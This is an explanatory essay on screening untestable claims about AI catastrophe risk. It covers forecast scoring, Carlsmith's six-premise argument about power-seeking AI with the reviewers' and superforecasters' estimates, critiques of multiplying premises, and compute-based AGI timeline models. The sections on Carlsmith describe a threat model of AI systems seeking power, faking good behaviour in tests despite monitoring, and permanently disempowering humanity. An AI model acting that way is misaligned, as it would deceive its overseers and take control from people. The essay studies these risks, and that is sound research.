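# How research communities screen claims about future technology risks that cannot yet be tested

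## Claims that no early outcome can settle

Some claims about future technology are unverifiable, meaning that nobody can observe the outcome soon enough to reward, punish or correct the people who make the claims. The events in question are too distant or too destructive. Research communities still have to decide which of these claims to believe, because money already depends on them. Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the effective altruism movement, raised its grant-making on global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, as Pierson and Gibert report in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. A filter is any practice a community uses to decide which claims to accept, doubt or drop, such as peer review or voting on an online forum.

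The claim that AI has about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 can serve as the test case. The figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The claim covers only extinction by that date, so a disaster that killed 90% of people would not count, nor would an extinction in 2101. Existential risk is a broader term that also includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive.

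The people who argue over such claims belong to a few overlapping groups. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls a second group the Existential Risk Studies community. It consists of staff at bodies such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and researchers elsewhere who deliberately align their work with the same goal. Forecasters put probabilities on questions of all kinds and are later scored on their accuracy. The best known are the superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

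Many of these people are connected through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Much of the writing appears on public forums, mainly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers comment and vote on it. Researchers now also study AI safety's epistemic culture, its shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge.

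### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow knows by the following day whether it rained, and she makes hundreds of these forecasts a year. A researcher who gives a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100 makes one forecast and will probably not live to 2100.

Both of them have made a probability forecast, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. When only two outcomes are possible, the forecast shrinks to one number, *p*, the stated chance that the event happens. A scoring rule turns that number into a grade once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950, is

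$$(p - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% earns (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. With natural logarithms the same forecast earns 0.36 in the rain and 1.20 in the dry. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

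The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Her logarithmic score is infinite, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes, so no number of later successes could make her average finite again.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.25. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the organisers had instead scored her by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, her expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better to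 exaggerate.

A score on one question is mostly luck. Forecasts on many questions can also be tested for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which someone forecast a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, ran this check on almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 places in the United States over two years. The National Weather Service's next-day forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.090 in the cool half of the year and 0.110 in the warm half. Someone who forecast the overall frequency of rain, about 22%, every day would have scored about 0.17. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. A useful forecaster must also give higher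 probabilities on wet days than on dry ones.

The record revealed many faults. When the Weather Channel, a commercial provider, gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead scored worse than the lazy forecaster's. It also deliberately avoided saying 50%, because it thought viewers would take the number as an admission of ignorance. Bickel and colleagues could find these faults because they could check the forecasts against whether it rained, and they point out that providers could use the results to correct future forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1977) had reported much earlier, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, that weather forecasters could formulate probability forecasts reliably.

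None of this carries over to a forecast of extinction, and the long wait is only part of the reason. Calibration needs repetition. Bickel and colleagues left out any probability that a provider had used fewer than 40 times, and they counted a forecast of *f* as calibrated if the observed frequency over *N* cases fell within

$$f \pm 2.576\sqrt{f(1-f)/N}$$

For a forecast of 3%, narrowing that band to one percentage point either side takes about 1,900 independent cases, and the AI claim has only one.

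Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 3%, another puts it at 0.3%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores would be 0.0009 and 0.000009, both excellent. The second forecaster gave survival a higher probability, but only by a factor of 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03, so the outcome would be almost no evidence for one forecast over the other. Their tenfold disagreement about the risk would remain largely unsettled unless other evidence bore on it.

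### How feedback goes missing

Economic research on paying people for information offers a way to sort these cases. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for getting honest answers that nobody can check at the time. He considers a person who wants information that others hold, and classifies the problem by who can see the truth and when. A sales forecast for the next quarter is the easy case because the manager will see the figures in three months and can then use a proper scoring rule to set the payment. An eyewitness account of a crime is harder because the officer was not there and can no longer observe what happened. Claims about future technology face three other obstacles.

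The first is distance. Somebody may observe the outcome, but so late that the forecaster and her audience may both be dead. Lehmann treats long-term forecasts as information that the person asking will in effect never see. Delay and doubt about checking do not by themselves remove the incentive to answer honestly. A proper scoring rule stays proper if the organiser scores only a random fraction of the answers, because every expected score is multiplied by the same constant and the honest answer's remains the highest. In Lehmann's example, an organiser can pay people for honest guesses about which of ten studies would replicate, so long as there is some chance that somebody will repeat at least one of them. But distance does prevent forecasters from learning from their errors, so one with a consistent error of the Weather Channel's kind could carry it through a whole career.

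Some outcomes can never be observed, however long anyone waits. Lehmann puts causal effects in the same class as long-term forecasts, but causal effects have no date on which they resolve. If a government delays the release of an AI system and no disaster follows, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had allowed the release. The claim "the delay prevented a disaster" depends on that unobserved alternative, so no outcome can settle it. Most advice on how to reduce existential risk has this form.

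The remaining obstacle is peculiar to catastrophes, because the event itself eliminates the reward for predicting it. In Lehmann's everyday example, a firm asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt this quarter and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm fails, she gets nothing whatever she answered. Her pay therefore depends only on the cases where the firm survives, and in those cases zero is the most accurate answer. The same applies to extinction. A forecaster who believes the chance is 3% but is scored only if humanity survives will receive a Brier penalty of 0.0009 for answering 3% and none for answering 0%. Under the logarithmic score, a mistaken 0% carries an infinite penalty, but this does not deter her because nobody would remain to impose it. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when forecasts are checked at random, but not when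 checking depends on the outcome.

Forecasters know that extinction questions give them an incentive to bet low, since they will get no score if everyone is dead. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* relays a complaint from a commenter called Linch, who describes the feedback loops for these questions on Metaculus as horrible. He says that some people have joked about betting low for this reason, and he hopes they are joking. Such jokes are poor evidence of how people actually forecast.

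People also put in less effort when they get no feedback. Working out what one believes about a hard question takes time, and in Lehmann's model a person who gains nothing from accuracy has no reason to spend it. The model assumes that people care only about the payment, but real experts often care what happens as a result of their advice. Lehmann acknowledges this when he sets aside advisers who have political views of their own. Such experts are probably the norm on AI risk. Someone who wants governments to act has a motive to state a high number, someone whose employer builds AI systems may have a motive to state a low one, and no early outcome will show either of them to be wrong.

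### False alarms and missed alarms

Reviewers can make two kinds of error when they screen warnings: they can accept a false one or dismiss a true one. Reducing the rate of one error tends to raise the rate of the other. Suppose that a community receives 100 warnings, 10 of them true, and reviewers grade each for the strength of its evidence. Some false warnings are argued impressively, and some true ones come early and are argued badly, so the grades overlap. With a strict pass mark, the reviewers might accept 5 of the 90 false warnings but only 4 of the 10 true ones. If they lower the mark enough to accept 9 true warnings, they might also accept 30 false ones. To reduce both errors, they need evidence that better distinguishes true warnings from false ones.

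The threshold for acting on a claim should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a precaution costs $1 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, it is worth its cost whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 1%. The larger the loss, the lower the threshold. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill take this reasoning very far. As Pierson and Gibert summarise their argument, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save more lives in expectation than the most effective charity working today, because so many people might live in the future. But a threshold that low excludes almost no alarm that has a coherent story behind it. A community with a limited budget must still choose among these alarms, and to do that it needs to know whether a risk is 3% or 0.003%.

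David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and the guest on that podcast, believes he has seen both errors. He thinks existential risk is not very high and that the focus on extinction from AI has been a harmful mistake. He argues that lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, which left deepfake pornography and AI-assisted fraud without the rules they needed, and that philanthropic money drew academic attention away from nearer problems. Yet he also credits effective altruists with being among the few groups that warned about pandemics before COVID-19. COVID-19 bore out that warning, but no outcome has confirmed his charge of a false alarm about AI, and nobody can check his account of the backlash against what would have happened without the lobbying.

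A weather service can count its false alarms and misses and adjust its forecasts. With warnings of extinction, a false alarm looks the same as a correct warning whose disaster has not yet happened or was averted by precautions, and a missed alarm leaves nobody to record it. Research communities therefore can't use experience to adjust the standard a claim must meet, and need other evidence to set it.

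A careful reader would first test the argument's premises and any numerical model behind it, then check how its proponents' past predictions turned out and whether any near-term event would distinguish between the rival views. The reader would next consider other people's judgments, including expert forecasts, market prices, peer review, endorsements and forum users' votes, before combining the results into a verdict on the 3%.

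## Breaking an argument into premises and testing each one

A claim like "AI could wipe us out" is too vague to test. It has no date, and two people could both accept it while one expects a disaster in 2035 and the other expects a slow decline over several centuries. A careful reader therefore starts by restating the claim so that a stranger could tell whether it had come true.

The 3% claim already has an outcome and a date (everyone dead by 2100), but the word "causes" needs a definition. If a terrorist released a pathogen that a chatbot had helped him design, some people would blame the AI and others would blame the terrorist. Whether the estimate is conditional also matters. Suppose only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could kill everyone, and it has a 40% chance of arriving in time. Then a 3% risk overall is the same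 as a 7.5% risk if AGI arrives, so two people who quote these different figures agree about the risk.

The reader then splits the claim into premises that together imply it, and gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. With three premises,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A \text{ and } B)$$

where the bar means "given that". The equation holds for any three claims, so if the answer is wrong, the fault lies in the numbers or in the choice of premises. Splitting the claim lets people check each premise against its own evidence. An economist may know a lot about whether companies would want to build a certain kind of AI and nothing about whether engineers could control it.

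### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the fear that people will lose control of AI systems that seek power. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. Their plans also take fairly accurate account of what they would gain by having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument has six premises, all dated to 2070 and each conditional on the ones before it:

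1. Developers will know how to build APS systems and be able to afford it (65%).
2. Developers will also have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
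5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. This isn't a rival estimate of the 3% claim. It is broader in one way, because it also counts futures in which people survive without any control over their fate. It is narrower in others, because it leaves out disasters in which people misuse obedient AI systems, and it stops thirty years earlier.

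Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because he finds the comparison hard to judge. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But a developer needs only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. The developer can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train it against any power-seeking that shows up in tests. A system might fake good behaviour in those tests, though he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for. He also gives the fifth premise 40%, because $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of a complete loss of human control.

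He warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also notes that the people he talks to most about these issues are mostly already worried about them.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the revised report gives no new figures for the premises. Without them, readers can't tell what changed his mind. He could have doubled the product by raising the third premise from 40% to 80%, or nearly doubled it by raising the first from 65% to 80% and the third and fifth from 40% to 50%. Each change would need different evidence to justify it.

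Some of the premises are also too broad to test directly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) recasts them as narrower claims. These include the claims that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve their own goals. Researchers can look for early signs of all this in existing AI systems, but not for early signs of permanent disempowerment, so the last premises depend much more on judgement.

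### What reviewers gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve allowed it to publish their reviews. Half of the twelve put the overall risk at 2% or less. The lowest figure, 0.00002%, came from David Thorstad, the philosopher who regards the focus on extinction from AI as a false alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave 65%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares accepts that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this number is much too low.

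The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecasters first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
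|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
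| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, but they nearly agree about when APS systems will become feasible, so they would learn little by arguing about the pace of AI progress. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on the third premise and 190 on the fifth.

Two people can also reach the same total for opposite reasons, which a survey of totals alone would not show. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at about 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar failures if the first three premises held. The engineer gave 90% for feasibility and 10% for the failures. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17%, while the engineer's would imply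 about 2.5%.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises and far more optimistic on the rest. Their medians imply a 42% chance that the first three all hold, twice his figure, but only a 0.5% chance that the last three then hold too, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust raw numbers from forecasters whose record on long-term questions is less proven. He also regards the sixth premise, which they put at 40%, as largely a question of ethics, since people could agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave that premise only 50%, partly because he thought the AI systems' values might turn out better than ours.

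### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to produce a small number, and some critics think it does so whether or not the event is unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed the first four, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two by Silver's estimates. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

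Yudkowsky mainly objects that forecasters treat the stages as independent. Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage while a weak one has a 10% chance. At the start, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying six of these chances together gives 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is 27%, because half of all candidates are strong and a strong one has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing them all. After seeing the candidate pass four stages, a forecaster should be almost certain that he is strong and give him about an 81% chance of passing the last two.

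The same could happen with AI. If systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage, governments have probably responded badly to earlier warnings, which makes them more likely to fail again at the fifth premise. Carlsmith allows for this by making every probability conditional on the earlier premises, and he says the fourth becomes much more likely once the second and third are true. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) gives the same defence of his own estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them, which Yudkowsky had singled out as an egregious case. But Kaufman concedes that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen and to adjust an estimate fully.

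Comparing the product with a direct estimate gives a rough check. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, and their direct estimate was 1%. Both direct estimates are higher than the products, as Yudkowsky would predict. This doesn't prove him right, since the direct estimates could be the less accurate ones, and a product of group medians need not match the group's median for the whole claim even if every member's estimates are consistent.

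Part of the gap may come from routes to catastrophe that the premises omit. A catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false, so Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, wanted a larger correction. He argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the premises describe how to avoid a catastrophe, when people should ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly objected that survival may itself require many things to go right. If there were five, and each had a 90% chance given that the earlier ones had gone right, humanity would have only a 59% chance of surviving.

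That reversal can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a writer can commit the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy by listing many separate ways for something to happen. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of disaster, and a writer motivated to be pessimistic can always add another. In both kinds of argument, the number of items listed can strongly affect the final estimate.

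The number of premises matters because people also tend to prefer moderate probabilities, another habit that Yudkowsky describes. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% will give six premises a joint probability of at most 26% and twelve premises at most 7%. To check for this, a reader can merge premises and see whether the result changes. Carlsmith did so in an appendix, using three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his figures consistent, so the match is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. He also argues, in a reply on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that a forecaster who refuses to split a claim may overlook how many things have to happen for it to be true.

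Kaufman thinks the method usually helps. Businesses estimate the share of customers who will complete each step towards a purchase and multiply the shares, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses soon find out how many people bought something, while nobody will get such feedback on Carlsmith's fifth premise in time to use it.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities

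Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, claims that multiplying the premises' probabilities usually makes the risk look too high. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. When he searched the archives of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for arguments with explicit steps and probabilities, he found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it, so he adapted Carlsmith's premises into a survey. He took the invention of AGI as given, dropped the 2070 deadline and left out cases in which people deliberately set an AI to do harm. Forty-two people answered. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

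Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplies the six answers. Bates ran this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The results are lopsided because a high draw cannot offset a low one. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% does not change the product.

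To get his headline figure of 1.6%, he converted each of these probabilities *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean of the odds (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) and converted the result back into a probability. An employee of the foundation behind the contest, who had no part in judging it, objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody should bet on such a number. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of disaster is the plain average, 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Anyone who trusted the 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 if the disaster happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, although the bet earns $5 on average.

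Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean, whichever of the competing figures for the plain average is right. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so in theory random sampling should leave the plain average near 18.7%. Bates gives a plain average of perhaps 15%, and his critic used 9.65%.

Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, and his critic largely agreed. They disagreed about whether the 5,000 results count as different people's forecasts. Bates himself describes them as worlds we might be living in, and the plain average is correct for a bet on which world we are in. His stronger point is that a single figure doesn't show how widely the results vary. If the risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, research that shows which is the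 case would be very valuable. He thinks the best premise to research is whether misaligned AI could go on to disempower humanity. His respondents averaged 57% on it, and the 14 self-described experts among them averaged 76%.

The spread also has a weakness, because the random draws ignore correlations between a person's answers. Someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may also think they will be hard to contain, and for the same reasons. The computer pairs her answer about alignment with someone else's answer about containment. Bates concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle" to this problem.

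### Mistakes in the argument itself

All these estimates assume that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's reasoning is correct. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

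$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The expert supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*).

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that the risk is 10⁻⁹ if the safety argument is sound, that the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk is 10⁻⁴ if it does. Then

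$$P(X) = 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-4}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-7}$$

which is a hundred times the risk that the safety argument gives. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so a better calculation that cut the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total. The CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. A figure like that describes the physics on the assumption that the physicists have made no mistake, and the chance that they have is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

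Ord and colleagues find a 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw plausible, and if anything optimistic. They cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An influential safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, also had a flaw. It put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, partly because stars and planets had survived natural collisions of the same sort. But nobody could be alive to observe that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² a year, though it depends on further assumptions that could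 also be wrong.

The risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how large it is. If it were 10⁻⁸ in the invented example, the total would stay at about 10⁻⁹. The formula therefore can't show that the collider was dangerous, but it does show that a safety report must address the possibility that its argument is wrong. The best way to do that is to add separate arguments, as Steven Giddings and Mangano did for black holes. They argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If black holes were stable instead, they should also keep their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly.

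One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even a 10% chance that the method is right is enough to raise a risk estimate of 10⁻⁹ substantially if the method would have put the risk at 10⁻⁶.

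The correction matters most for very small probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error would hardly change Carlsmith's 5%, but it could raise Thorstad's 0.00002% many times over. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that Thorstad has misjudged the problem and that the risk in that case is 5%. The total would be at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his figure. That is still far below Carlsmith's estimate, so Thorstad could accept the correction and still think the alarm is mistaken.

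Carlsmith's argument may well have a much larger chance of error than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation, modelling and background theory. Carlsmith's calculation is a single line, but Thorstad and another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, questioned the theory behind it, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. If the theory has an even chance of being wrong, the overall risk estimate depends as much on how dangerous AI would be if it is wrong as on all six of Carlsmith's numbers, and his premises don't address that possibility.

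### Conditionals treated as facts

Even a sound argument can mislead if people forget its conditions. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described this in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), a paper about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. A writer begins with a possible development, such as "if nanotechnology lets people live for centuries", then adds a demand, such as "then we must decide now who will get the treatment". The writer first presents the technology as merely possible, then treats it as something that will happen and needs attention today. Nordmann thought that both enthusiasts and critics of such technologies reasoned this way. He also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not direct it at incredible futures while real developments need it.

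If Carlsmith's first three premises are true, his other numbers imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe. Quoting the 25% without that condition overstates his estimate by a factor of five. Written probabilities make this mistake easier to catch, because a reader can see that the 65%, 80% and 40% he assigned to those premises have been left out.

Testing each premise does not answer Nordmann's complaint about attention. In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache replied to that complaint by arguing that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought ethicists should choose their subjects by how much is at stake, rather than confine themselves to what is current or most likely. In 2010, Armin Grunwald took a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. He accepted that far-off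 visions are a poor basis for practical advice, but thought philosophers could usefully explore what such visions assume and imply.

Roache's reply is strongest where preparation takes a long time. If engineers need twenty years to learn how to control a technology, they cannot wait until it exists. But people cannot choose between speculative dangers on high stakes alone, and Nordmann's objection has most force where people can only guess how likely each "if" is.

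## Testing a numerical forecasting model

Carlsmith's first premise depends on when developers could build a certain kind of AI. Researchers often forecast such dates with numerical models, which calculate a year from inputs such as the price of computing. The year has a limited effect on Carlsmith's risk estimate, which would have risen only from 5% to 8% if he had given the first premise 100% instead of 65%. It strongly affects what people do, though, because a funder who expects AGI in 2030 has little reason to pay for research that will take until 2045.

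A reader can test a numerical forecasting model long before the date it predicts. She starts by writing down the equation, because a description in words can hide strange behaviour. She then runs the equation over past years to see whether it reproduces what happened. Next she does a sensitivity analysis, varying each input across the range that the evidence allows and recording how far the predicted date moves. She also looks for inputs entered as single exact numbers, since the published range of dates leaves out any uncertainty about them. Finally, she runs the code to check it against the description, because the two may not match.

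Critics have applied these checks to two influential models of AI progress. The median date in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020) was in the 2050s. In the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, it was only a few years away.

### How Biological Anchors reached the 2050s

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy described her report as informal, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* points out that it is 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Later writers often treat her date as a forecast of AGI, although AI could match people in most intellectual work for some years before it had so large an effect.

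Her model assumes that a shortage of computation is the main thing holding AI back. It counts computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so the model multiplies the operations that a developer can afford by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers call the product effective compute. Let *C* be the effective compute of the largest training run in 2020, *F* the amount that transformative AI would need with 2020's algorithms, and *g* the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If *g* stays constant,

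$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log(F/C)}{\log g}$$

GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that level about 29 years later, in 2049.

No value for *F* was available, so Cotra estimated it from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes her six estimates, or anchors, in a guide to the report. The lowest is the computation that a brain performs between birth and age 32. The highest is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, assuming that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

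Three more anchors assume a neural network that does as much processing as a brain for each second of experience. They differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it (up to about 17 minutes, 12 days or 32 years). Cotra calls this the horizon length and regarded it as her largest source of uncertainty. The remaining anchor assumes the network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

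For *g* she mostly extended existing trends. She assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together these give growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The one-line equation leaves out the fast growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she expected later, but its result is within a few years of her median.

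### What the measurements showed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with roughly predicting the data centre boom. But he thinks her forecast date was about twenty years too late. He compared her inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. By his account, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The worst error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year and Epoch AI put at 200%.

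Alexander's figure of 3.6 is probably too high. With *g* at 3.6, the equation gives 2041, a decade before Cotra's median. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of computation before any allowance for better algorithms, so he may have confused that number with Cotra's assumption. If her actual assumption was nearer 2.5, her error was larger than he reported.

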